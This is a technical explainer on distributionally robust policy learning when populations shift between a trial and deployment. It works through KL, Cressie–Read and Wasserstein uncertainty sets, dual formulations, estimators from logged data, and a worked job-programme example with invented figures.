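# Distributionally robust learning under unknown covariate and concept shift: KL, f-divergence and Wasserstein uncertainty sets

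## The problem: two unknown shifts between training and use

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods for choosing a decision rule or prediction model when the population it will be used on differs in unknown ways from the population that supplied the data. The methods grew out of statistics, operations research and control theory. They consider a set of distributions and pick the rule with the best worst-case result over that set, whereas ordinary learning estimates a single distribution and picks the rule that does best under it.

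The running example is adapted from Kido's *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022). A state government must decide which residents to admit to an employment support programme. Its only evidence comes from a randomised trial that another state ran. The trial state is the source population, and the adopting state is the target population. Residents of the two states may differ in age and work history. The two economies may also differ, so that the same kind of person benefits more from the programme in one state than in the other.

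### Logged data and the value of a policy

For each participant, the trial recorded a context X (age, past earnings, months out of work), an action A (1 for the programme, 0 for no programme) and an outcome Y (earnings afterwards). Such records are called logged data. Each participant has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what they would earn with the programme, and Y(0), what they would earn without it. The trial records only one of these, Y(A). In this literature, a "population" is the joint distribution of X, Y(0) and Y(1).

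A policy π assigns an action to each context. Its value in a population P is the average outcome when everyone in P gets the action that π assigns:

$$V(\pi;P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[Y(\pi(X))\big].$$

Economists call this quantity welfare and machine-learning researchers call it expected reward. Estimating it for a policy that the trial never followed takes one more ingredient, the propensity π₀(a | x), which is the probability that the data-collecting policy chose action a in context x. Then

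$$V(\pi;P)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{A=\pi(X)\}}{\pi_0(A\mid X)}\,Y\right].$$

If the trial assigned people by coin toss, every propensity is one half. The analyst keeps the participants whose assignment agreed with π and counts each one twice.

The formula needs assumptions, and *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) and *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) make the same three. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same context, the action is independent of the potential outcomes. Assigning actions by coin toss guarantees this, but it fails if a caseworker favours motivated applicants and X does not include motivation. Overlap means that every action has a propensity above some fixed positive floor in every context, so that no group lacks records of either action.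 The third assumption, bounded outcomes, mostly simplifies the proofs. Blanchet and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows the propensities, as in a trial, while Wang and colleagues estimate them. All of these assumptions concern the source population and do not help with the target.

Even a perfect trial can't identify the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0) given X in the source. It identifies the distribution of each outcome given X, but nobody both takes the programme and goes without it, so we never observe both outcomes for the same person. Some of the uncertainty sets in later sections depend on this joint distribution.

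Prediction can be written the same way, with a model's parameters as the policy and the negative of its loss as the outcome, so that a high policy value means a low expected loss. Prediction is easier in one respect, because a labelled example is enough to compute the loss of every candidate model. There are therefore no unobserved outcomes, and propensities are not needed.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

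Write p for densities in the source and q for densities in the target. Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, split the ratio of the two joint densities into a part for contexts and a part for outcomes given contexts:

$$\frac{q(x,y_0,y_1)}{p(x,y_0,y_1)}=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\times\frac{q(y_0,y_1\mid x)}{p(y_0,y_1\mid x)}.$$

A covariate shift changes the distribution of X but not the distribution of outcomes given X, so only the context ratio differs from one. A concept shift (some papers call it "concept drift") changes the distribution of outcomes given X. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate both with a firm that takes its American product recommendations to a new market. The new market may have fewer highly educated customers, which is covariate shift. Young, educated customers there may also prefer flash drives to the cloud storage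 that their American counterparts buy, which is concept shift. Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, list other causes of shift. Experimenters recruit unrepresentative groups, years pass between the trial and the programme, trial conditions differ from ordinary ones, and a trial may measure test scores when the policymaker cares about education more broadly.

Some invented figures for the job programme, in thousands of dollars of yearly earnings, make the difference concrete.

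| Group | Share in source | Share in target | Mean earnings without programme | Mean earnings with programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently unemployed | 80% | 50% | 20 | 19 |
| Long-term unemployed | 20% | 50% | 8 | 11 |

The course slightly hurts the recently unemployed, perhaps because it delays their job search. The policy that admits only the long-term unemployed has a value of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 11 = 18.2 in the source.

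Suppose first that only the mix of people changes. If the government knows the contexts of its own residents, it can reweight the trial. Each recently unemployed participant gets the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each long-term unemployed participant gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The reweighted average is 15.5, exactly the value that the policy would have in the target. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, give the general formula, which multiplies each logged outcome by two ratios:

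$$V(\pi;Q)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\cdot\frac{\pi(A\mid X)}{\pi_0(A\mid X)}\;Y\right].$$

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the new policy chooses a, which is 0 or 1 for the policies above. The formula is symmetric in context and action because the two can be treated together as the covariate. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, so changing from the old policy to the new one is itself a covariate shift. The context ratio is harder to obtain, since even in a randomised trial, where the propensities are known, the analyst has to estimate q(x)/p(x) from samples of both populations. Large weights also make the estimate noisy. The method fails if the target contains a kind of person whom the source lacks, because no finite weight can make up for a group with no data.

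Now suppose the responses change too. The course prepares people for warehouse jobs that the target state doesn't have, so long-term unemployed residents who take it there earn 7 instead of 11. The value of the same policy drops to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 7 = 13.5, and the best policy becomes to admit no one, which yields 14. Yet the trial data and the contexts of the target residents are the same as before. The government therefore can't tell which case it faces, even though the best policy differs between them, and more data of the same kind would not help. The target value is unidentified under concept shift unless we have outcomes from the target or make an assumption in their place. A common assumption is that responses carry over unchanged. Kido calls the resulting method the naive approach and points out that the assumption cannot be tested with the available data.

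Because of this asymmetry, Wang and colleagues recommend correcting for the covariate shift directly when target contexts are available, and using worst-case reasoning only for the change in responses. Without target contexts, as when a firm has not yet opened in a market, both shifts are unknown and the worst case has to cover both.

### When covariate shift changes the best policy

Covariate shift changes a policy's value, but whether it changes which policy is best depends on which policies are allowed. If any policy is allowed, the best one decides separately for each context and admits exactly those people whose treatment effect given X (the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE) is positive. Covariate shift doesn't change these effects, only how much each context counts in the total, so the best decision in a context is the same whether that context holds 20% or 50% of residents.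 Mo and colleagues prove this for any reweighting of contexts. In the invented figures, admitting only the long-term unemployed is best in both states.

A restriction on policies forces contexts to share a decision, so the best policy depends on the mix of contexts. Suppose the law allows only two policies, admit everyone or admit no one. In the source trial, admitting everyone yields 17.4 and admitting no one yields 17.6, so admitting no one is better. In the target, with responses unchanged, the values are 15 and 14, so admitting everyone is better. Real restrictions, such as a linear score, a shallow decision tree or a fixed budget, are milder but work the same way.

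The argument depends only on the treatment effects, as Mo and colleagues also note, so some concept shifts don't affect the choice of policy either. A recession that cuts everyone's earnings by 2, with or without the programme, lowers the value of every policy by 2 and does not change their ranking.

A similar result holds for prediction, with a correct model in the role of the unrestricted policy class. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) restates this result, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out in 2000. If the model class contains the truth, ordinary maximum likelihood on source data finds the best model without weights, but a wrong model fitted without weights can be far from the best one for the target. For example, a straight line can match a curve only over some stretch of X, and the weights determine which stretch.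 *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) therefore recommends reweighting for such over-constrained models.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, sharpen the result for finite samples. For a broad range of correct parametric models they show that the excess loss of unweighted maximum likelihood in the target shrinks at the rate

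$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where n is the number of source examples and the two matrices are the Fisher information in target and source, a measure of how sharply data from each population pin down the parameters. No algorithm can beat this by more than a constant factor. The title overstates things a little, since the proof covers models with a fixed number of parameters, and Ge and colleagues themselves cite work on more flexible kernel models in which unweighted fitting is suboptimal.

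The trace in that formula shows that covariate shift can slow learning even when it leaves the best model unchanged. If the source data contain little information about the parameters that matter most in the target, the trace is large and learning is slow. Blanchet and colleagues describe the same problem for policies. A group that is rare in the source supplies few records, so the learned policy may well treat it wrongly. That mistake has little effect on average performance in the source, but a large effect in the target if the group is common there. The claim that covariate shift does not matter for an unrestricted policy therefore applies only when data are unlimited.

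### The max-min objective

When the target value is unidentified, maximising it is no longer a usable goal. Distributionally robust learning puts another in its place:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\inf_{Q\in\mathcal U(\delta)}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[Y(\pi(X))\big].$$

Π is the class of allowed policies. 𝒰(δ) is the uncertainty set (many papers say "ambiguity set"), the collection of target populations that the analyst is prepared to consider, and the radius δ sets its size. The inner infimum is the robust policy value, the lowest value of π over the set. Adjaho and Christensen describe the problem as a two-player game. The policymaker first chooses a policy, then an adversary, usually called nature, picks the population where that policy has the lowest value.

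We can solve the job programme example by hand if the uncertainty set contains only two target populations, both with the 50/50 mix. In one, people respond as they did in the trial, and in the other, the course prepares them for jobs that don't exist.

| Policy | Responses carry over | Course misses the local jobs | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the long-term unemployed | 15.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
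| Admit everyone | 15.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Admit the recently unemployed | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Admit no one | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The robust choice is to admit no one. If the true target belongs to the set, this policy is guaranteed to yield at least its robust value, here 14. But if the responses do carry over, the state forgoes 1.5 per resident, and if the true target lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer holds. The result therefore depends on which populations the set includes, and the next four sections cover four ways to choose them.

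*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the wider field, traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early uncertainty sets followed Scarf and contained every distribution with given moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions however much data the analyst has. Later researchers used balls, which contain all distributions within distance δ of a reference distribution. In much of that work, the reference is the observed sample, and δ shrinks towards zero as the sample grows because sampling error is the only concern. Kido stresses that policy learning across populations is different. The ball is centred on the source population and its radius stays fixed, because a larger trial in one state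 does not make the other state more similar.

The robust regret of a learned policy is the gap between its robust value and the best robust value of any policy in Π. It measures how well the analyst has solved the max-min problem, and a policy with zero robust regret can still be far from the best policy for the actual target. "Doubly robust" estimators, which appear in many of the same papers, combine a model of the propensities with a model of the outcomes. They remain correct in large samples if either model is right, but they do not protect against a change of population.

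### Measuring how far apart two populations are

A ball needs a distance. The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a target Q from a source P,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right],$$

where dQ/dP is the density ratio. For the mix of unemployed residents, 80/20 in the source and 50/50 in the target, it equals 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223. With the roles exchanged it comes to about 0.193, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense.

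KL belongs to a family. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right].$$

Setting f(t) = t log t gives KL. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives a chi-square divergence, which for the two mixes is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5² = 0.5625. Setting f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, which is 0.3, the share of people who would have to change groups to turn one mix into the other.

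All of these divergences depend only on the density ratio, and this has two consequences. The first concerns absolute continuity, the condition that Q gives zero probability to every event that has zero probability under P. When this condition fails, the density ratio does not exist and the KL divergence is infinite. For example, if every participant in some context earned exactly 20 in the trial and similar people in the target earn exactly 19.9, no KL ball of finite radius around the source contains that target. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) attributes this exclusion to the growth of f. Such targets are excluded whenever f(t)/t goes to infinity with t, as it does for KL and for (t − 1)². Total variation balls can contain them because the f for total variation grows only in proportion to t.

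The other consequence is that f-divergences don't measure how far apart the values are. Adjaho and Christensen illustrate this with households' distance from school. In the source country, 80% of households live 2 miles away, 10% live 1 mile away and 10% live 10 miles away. One target country has 80% at 1 mile and another has 80% at 10 miles, with the remaining households in each split equally between the other two distances. Both targets have a KL divergence of about 1.456 from the source, even though the most common distance changes by 1 mile in the first and 8 miles in the second.

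Wasserstein distance does take account of the values. Its order-1 version is the least average cost of moving probability mass until P has become Q:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(Z,Z')\big],$$

where γ ranges over all joint distributions of a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z follows P and Z′ follows Q, and d is the cost of moving from one point to another. If the recently unemployed have been out of work for 3 months and the long-term unemployed for 18, turning the source mix into the target mix means moving 30% of the mass by 15 months, so the distance is 4.5 months. In the school example, the nearby target is 0.70 miles from the source and the remote one is 5.60. The earnings of 20 and 19.9, infinitely far apart in KL, are 0.1 apart here. In return the analyst has to choose d, and a d that covers both contexts and outcomes must put months and dollars on a common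 scale.

### From infinitely many distributions to one number

The robust value is an infimum over every distribution in a ball, which looks impossible to compute. The way out is a dual problem: a second optimisation problem whose every candidate solution gives a lower bound on the first. Take a KL ball of radius δ. Instead of forbidding nature to leave the ball, charge a price α ≥ 0 for each unit of divergence and refund αδ, the cost of the allowance. For any population inside the ball the charge is no larger than the refund, so the lowest total that nature can reach under this scheme is at or below the true worst case. For KL the lowest total has a closed form, and the best of the resulting bounds is

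$$\sup_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

Blanchet and colleagues prove that this best bound equals the robust value exactly (strong duality). Suppose the outcome is 1 if a person finds a job and 0 if not, half the people in the source find one under the policy, and δ = 0.0201. The lower bound is 0.360 when the multiplier on the divergence constraint is 1, 0.374 when it is 5, and 0.400 at the best multiplier, about 2.47. This bound is attained, because a population in which 40% find jobs lies on the edge of the ball.

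One number is enough because the dual has one variable for each constraint of the original problem, however many unknowns that problem has. A distribution may have infinitely many degrees of freedom, but the ball imposes only one constraint. (The requirement that probabilities sum to one also has a dual variable, which the KL formula has already eliminated.) In the general pattern that Kuhn and colleagues describe, the worst-case problem has infinitely many variables and finitely many constraints, and its dual has finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. Wasserstein balls follow this pattern too. Their dual variable is a penalty per unit of distance, and the infinitely many constraints reduce to finding, for each source point, the worst place to move it given that penalty. In both cases the remaining expectation is over the source population alone. For the KL ball above, we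 can estimate it from logged data with propensity weights. A Wasserstein ball in which contexts and outcomes shift together is harder, because the expectation then involves both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person, and even a perfect trial doesn't reveal how the two are related. Adjaho and Christensen show that without further assumptions the data can only bound the robust value in that case.

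## One divergence ball around the joint distribution

The most economical way to cover both shifts is to put a single KL ball around the whole source population, contexts and potential outcomes together:

$$\mathcal U(\delta)=\{Q:\ Q\ll P,\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\delta\}.$$

The notation Q ≪ P means that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Blanchet and colleagues introduced this set for policy learning in 2020, and *Management Science* published the work in 2023 as *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*. Later papers usually cite it as Si et al., after Nian Si. The analyst has to specify how far the target may lie from the source, but not in which direction. A single radius, δ, limits changes in the mix of people, changes in how they respond, and any combination of the two.

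Every distribution Q in the set reweights the source distribution P. Each case, meaning a context together with its potential outcomes, gets a weight L = dQ/dP, and the weights average one under P. A target in the set may have twice as many long-term unemployed people who did badly on the course, but it can't have a kind of person or a level of earnings that the source lacks. Adjaho and Christensen regard this as a real restriction in applications.

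### The worst-case population

Fix a policy π and write Y for the outcome Y(π(X)) that it produces. Nature wants to make E[LY] as small as possible, subject to E[L] = 1 and E[L log L] ≤ δ, with both expectations taken over the source. As before, replace the limit δ with a price α per unit of divergence. Nature then minimises E[LY] + αE[L log L]. To solve this, define

$$L_\alpha=\frac{e^{-Y/\alpha}}{W(\alpha)},\qquad W(\alpha)=\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-Y/\alpha}\big].$$

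Taking logarithms gives Y = −α log L_α − α log W(α). Put this into nature's objective and it becomes

$$\mathbb E_P[LY]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_P[L\log L]=\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\!\left[L\log\frac{L}{L_\alpha}\right]-\alpha\log W(\alpha).$$

The first term on the right is α times the KL divergence of the population with weights L from the population with weights L_α. It is never negative and is zero only when L = L_α. So for fixed α, the total is smallest at L = L_α, where it equals −α log W(α). Subtracting αδ gives the one-dimensional dual from the previous section.

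The derivation also shows why the best of these lower bounds is exact. Adjust α until the population with weights L_α has a divergence of exactly δ. That population is now a member of the ball, the charge equals the refund, and its policy value equals the bound. (If the lowest outcome has probability p in the source and δ is at least log(1/p), nature can afford to move everyone to that outcome. The best α is then zero and the robust value is simply the lowest outcome.)

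The weights fall exponentially as the outcome rises, so a case whose outcome is lower by α gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight. A small δ gives a large α, which makes the weights vary less. Suppose that under the policy that admits only the long-term unemployed, everyone earns exactly their group's mean, so 80% of people earn 20 and 20% earn 11. Let δ be 0.223, the divergence between the 80/20 and 50/50 mixes. The best multiplier is then α = 9/log 4 ≈ 6.49, which gives each low earner four times the weight of a high earner. This makes the worst-case population a 50/50 mix and lowers the value from 18.2 to a robust value of 15.5.

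One can also replace the ball with a penalty on divergence, weighted by a fixed α. Kuhn and colleagues describe a line of work in control theory in which an adversary may distort the noise in a system in any way, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from a Gaussian baseline. For policies, maximising the robust objective at a fixed α is the same as maximising expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion of degree 1/α.

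### Small radii and other divergences

For small δ there is a formula without any optimisation. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, expanded the worst case in powers of the square root of δ. In the notation used here, the expansion for the lowest value is

$$\inf_{Q\in\mathcal U(\delta)}\mathbb E_Q[Y]=\mathbb E_P[Y]-\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_P(Y)}+\frac{\kappa_3(Y)}{3\,\mathrm{Var}_P(Y)}\,\delta+O(\delta^{3/2}),$$

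where κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when the distribution has a long lower tail. The outcome must vary, and its extremes must be rare enough for E[e^{θY}] to be finite when θ is near zero. Bounded outcomes always meet this last condition.

The square root arises because a mild tilt with β = 1/α lowers the mean by about β Var(Y), while the divergence is only about β² Var(Y)/2. Setting the divergence equal to δ and solving for β gives a drop in the mean of √(2δ Var(Y)). A radius of 0.01 lowers the mean by 0.14 standard deviations, and a radius four times as large lowers it by only twice as much. In the example above, the first two terms give 15.8 and the third lowers this to 15.4, against an exact value of 15.5.

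To leading order, robust learning favors policies with a high mean outcome and low variance. The variance is taken over everyone the policy treats, so it includes differences between groups as well as chance variation within them. Raising the earnings of the worst-off improves the objective both by increasing the mean and by reducing the variance.

Blanchet and colleagues extend the method to the Cressie–Read family of f-divergences, which has one member for each k > 1:

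$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

As k approaches 1 this becomes KL, and k = 2 gives half the chi-square divergence. The dual again has a single variable, now a threshold η on the outcome scale:

$$\sup_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-c_k(\delta)\,\mathbb E_P\big[(\eta-Y)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}\Big\},$$

with k_* = k/(k−1) and c_k(δ) = (1 + k(k−1)δ)^{1/k}. The subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The worst-case weights are proportional to (η − Y)₊ raised to the power 1/(k−1), so cases above the threshold vanish from the worst-case population. KL, by contrast, leaves every case some weight as long as α is positive. For k = 2 the weights fall in a straight line. As long as none of them would have to go negative, the robust value is exactly the mean minus √(2δ Var(Y)). All members of the family have the same curvature at t = 1 and therefore agree for small radii. They part ways as δ grows.

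### The set does not separate the two shifts

The KL dual depends on the source population only through E[e^{−Y/α}], and the Cressie–Read dual only through the average of another function of Y. A policy's robust value therefore depends only on the overall distribution of outcomes it produces, not on which people get which outcomes.

This is convenient for estimation, because logged data identify that histogram and the relationship between Y(0) and Y(1) isn't needed. But it discards information about how earnings depend on context. For example, two source states can both have 80% of people earning 20 under the policy and 20% earning 11. In the first state, the recently unemployed all earn 20 and the long-term unemployed all earn 11. In the second, the same 80/20 split holds within every group, so context doesn't help predict earnings. With δ = 0.223, both states have a robust value of 15.5.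 The worst case for the first state is a pure covariate shift, in which the long-term unemployed grow from 20% to 50% of the population. The worst case for the second is a pure concept shift, in which the mix of people stays the same but the share earning 11 rises from 20% to 50% in every group.

In general, the worst-case weight splits into one factor for each shift:

$$\frac{e^{-y/\alpha}}{W(\alpha)}=\frac{\mathbb E_P[e^{-Y/\alpha}\mid X=x]}{W(\alpha)}\times\frac{e^{-y/\alpha}}{\mathbb E_P[e^{-Y/\alpha}\mid X=x]}.$$

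The first factor enlarges the groups that do badly under the policy, and the second worsens outcomes within each group. The analyst cannot control how the shift is divided between the two.

Suppose the adopting government checks its records and finds that its residents have exactly the same mix of contexts as the trial. In the first state, no reweighting of the source can then lower the value, so the guaranteed value should rise to 18.2. In the second state, it should stay at 15.5. The joint ball yields 15.5 for both because it cannot use the new information. However, KL divergence divides exactly into a part for contexts and a part for outcomes given contexts, so each part can have its own budget.

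### Binary outcomes: the ranking never changes

The dependence on the histogram alone has a drastic consequence when outcomes are binary. Let Y be 1 if a person finds a job and 0 otherwise, and let p be the success rate of a policy in the source. The histogram now consists of the single number p, and the dual becomes

$$r(p)=\sup_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\big(1-p\,(1-e^{-1/\alpha})\big)-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

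For any fixed α > 0, the expression in braces increases strictly with p. If two policies have success rates p₁ > p₂ and r(p₂) > 0, then the best α for the second policy is positive, because α = 0 would give the lowest outcome, which is zero. Using that same α for the first policy gives more than r(p₂), and the best α for the first policy gives at least as much, so r(p₁) > r(p₂).

With δ = 0.1, success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 fall to robust values of about 0.378 and 0.280. The order stays the same, and this holds for every radius and every class of policies, except that policies with low success rates can tie. When a policy's success rate p is at most 1 − e^{−δ}, about 0.095 here, the ball contains a population in which nobody succeeds, so the policy's robust value is zero. A source-optimal policy is therefore always robust-optimal too. With binary outcomes and unlimited data, the robust method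 gives a more cautious value but selects the same policy.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the law allowed only two policies and a covariate shift reversed their order. Such reversals also happen with binary outcomes, but the max-min problem does not detect them because it compares each policy's worst case, and those worst cases may occur in different populations.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) had found the same thing for classification in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They use the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. They prove that, for any f-divergence ball, the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does, except that classifiers tie once their worst-case rate reaches 1. Tuning a model by its worst-case error therefore selects the settings with the lowest error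 on the training distribution.

In practice one trains a classifier on a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, such as the logistic loss, which takes many values rather than two. Hu and colleagues show that this mostly does not restore robustness. With unlimited data, an unrestricted model and a standard substitute loss, robust training has a solution that matches the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and a restricted model, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss puts more emphasis on badly misclassified examples, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers and generally does not improve the 0-1 loss at test time. They attribute the failure to the 0-1 loss and to a ball that allows too many kinds of shift. They propose structural assumptions that limit how the distribution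 can shift.

The result does not carry over to outcomes with three or more values, because two policies can then have the same mean and different spreads. It also fails when actions have different costs. Suppose doing nothing succeeds 30% of the time and costs 0.30, while a letter succeeds 39% of the time and costs 0.38. The average net outcomes are 0.00 and 0.01, so the letter is better on average. With δ = 0.1, the robust values are about −0.187 and −0.197, so doing nothing is better under the robust criterion. The letter's success rate is nearer one half, so its outcome has a larger variance, which lowers its worst-case mean over the ball.

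### Estimating the robust value from logged data

The dual needs the average of e^{−Y/α} under a policy that the trial did not follow. Blanchet and colleagues assume known propensities and estimate it with a weighted average:

$$\widehat W(\pi,\alpha)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-Y_i/\alpha}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}.$$

They then maximise −α log Ŵ(π, α) − αδ over α. The function is concave, so a few Newton steps are normally enough. Blanchet and colleagues point out that an earlier estimator, by Louis Faury and colleagues, does not converge to the robust value however much data one has, because it puts the propensity weight inside the exponential.

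*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) shows that dividing by the sum of the weights, rather than by n, is essential even though the weights average one in large samples. Suppose the weights happen to average 0.9 and the analyst divides by n. For large α, the estimated objective then grows like α(−log 0.9 − δ), where −log 0.9 is about 0.105. If δ = 0.1, the objective increases without limit and the estimated worst-case value is infinite. In ordinary policy evaluation, an average weight of 0.9 would only make the estimate somewhat wrong.

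For a fixed policy, the error of the normalised estimate shrinks like 1/√n. Writing L* for the worst-case weights and α* for the best multiplier, we can put the limiting variance from the central limit theorem of Blanchet and colleagues in the form

$$\sigma^2=(\alpha^*)^2\;\mathbb E_P\!\left[\frac{(L^*-1)^2}{\pi_0(\pi(X)\mid X)}\right].$$

For the binary outcome with a success rate of 0.5, δ = 0.1 and assignment by coin toss, a trial of 1,000 people gives a standard error of about 0.021 for the worst-case policy value. The standard error for the ordinary policy value is 0.022, so the worst case is no harder to estimate than the average in this example.

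Learning a policy means maximising the estimate over π as well. The algorithm first fixes α and looks for the policy with the lowest Ŵ, which is an ordinary policy-learning problem with e^{−Y/α} as the loss. It then updates α for that policy and repeats both steps. The joint problem is not concave, so the procedure may stop at a local optimum.

The robust regret of an exact maximiser is, with high probability, at most a constant times κ/√n plus smaller terms. Here κ measures the complexity of the policy class by counting how many policies disagree on a substantial share of contexts. For a finite class, κ is at most the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. Blanchet and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the κ/√n rate is the best possible. With two actions, outcomes between 0 and M, and δ up to 0.226, every learning method has an expected robust regret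 of at least Mκ/(100√n) for some source population.

The upper bound for continuous outcomes has large constants. It contains the factor 1/(bη), where η is the smallest propensity and b is a floor under the density of outcomes given context. The floor must hold over the entire range of outcomes, so earnings data with a thin upper tail will have a tiny b. Even in the most favourable case (outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, assignment by coin toss and κ = 1), the leading term is about 464/√n, which drops below 1, the largest regret possible, only after some 215,000 participants. The theorem is therefore best read as a statement about the rate. The density floor also matters for the rate. For the wider family of divergences, Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong for prediction, in which the best possible rate without the floor is about n^{−1/3} at k =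 1.5.

### Unknown propensities

A government that learns from its own case files instead of a trial has to estimate propensities, the probabilities that caseworkers chose each option. If it plugs these estimates into the weighted estimator, their errors carry over directly to the estimated robust value, and flexible machine-learning estimates often converge more slowly than 1/√n. Ordinary policy evaluation usually addresses this with a doubly robust estimator, which uses the propensity weights only to correct the errors of its outcome model. The final error is then roughly the product of the two models' errors, which is small even if each shrinks slowly.

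The KL dual gets in the way of this cure. The quantity to predict is e^{−Y/α}, which changes with α, so a direct approach would need a separate regression for every possible α. Kallus and colleagues avoid this when the task is to evaluate a single policy. They first get a rough estimate of the best multiplier from the weighted estimator. At that one value they fit two regressions, for e^{−Y/α} and for Y e^{−Y/α}. Why two? The best α is the point where the derivative of the dual is zero, and the derivative contains both averages. Each average has the doubly robust form

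$$\widehat W_j(\alpha)=\frac1N\sum_i\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat f_j(X_i,a)+\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\hat\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\Big(Y_i^{\,j}e^{-Y_i/\alpha}-\hat f_j(X_i,A_i)\Big)\right],$$

with j = 0 or 1 and f̂ for the fitted regressions. The analyst fits the regressions and propensities on one part of the data and applies them to another, then solves for α and reads off the robust value.

The estimate converges at the rate 1/√N if the error of the propensities, multiplied by the combined error of the regressions and the initial α, shrinks faster than 1/√N. This holds if each error shrinks faster than N^{−1/4}. The estimate's limiting variance is the smallest that any regular estimator can have, so it improves on the weighted estimator even when the propensities are known.

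Learning is harder because each candidate policy has its own best α, so a single rough guess will not work for all of them. Kallus and colleagues therefore estimate the regressions across the whole range of α. They use a random forest to find logged cases that resemble a given context and action, then predict the outcome for any α with a weighted average of e^{−Y/α} over those cases. The robust regret again falls like 1/√N under a similar condition on the product of errors, but the running time grows with the square of the sample size rather than linearly.

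A simulation by Kallus and colleagues suggests that the doubly robust method improves evaluation but barely improves learning. It has contexts spread evenly over a square, five actions with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5, and radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In large samples, the doubly robust estimate of the robust value has a mean squared error up to ten times smaller than that of the weighted estimate, according to the conference slides of Wang, Kallus and colleagues, *Doubly Robust Distributional Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. With about 10,000 records or more, it is competitive with methods that use the true propensities. It can be less stable than the weighted estimator when a small sample, a large radius and unknown propensities occur together. Policies learned with the doubly robust method have a robust value only about 1% higher than those learned with the weighted method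 at δ = 0.1, and the advantage is smaller at larger radii. Kallus and colleagues advise trying both learning methods and using the doubly robust estimate to choose between the resulting policies.

### Simulations with a known source

Blanchet and colleagues test their learning method on artificial data with three actions and normally distributed outcomes. (Normal outcomes are unbounded, so the theorems above do not strictly apply.) In this setting an unrestricted robust policy picks the action with the highest value of

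$$\mu_a(x)-\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\alpha^*},$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the action's outcome. The variance penalty is the same in every context, so the policy moves the boundaries between actions in favour of the steadier ones. In the main experiment the standard deviations are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, and the true boundaries are curved while the policies must be linear. The comparison is with an ordinary linear policy and with POEM, an older method for logged data that penalises sampling variance.

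All robust training uses δ = 0.2. After 500 training cases, the average robust value at the same radius is 0.0998 for the robust policy, 0.0852 for the ordinary one and 0.0621 for POEM. After 2,500 cases, the averages are 0.1170, 0.1135 and 0.1057. Each average is over 1,000 repetitions, with a standard error of 0.0014 or less. The robust policy also has a higher robust value than the other two at test radii from 0.02 to 0.4.

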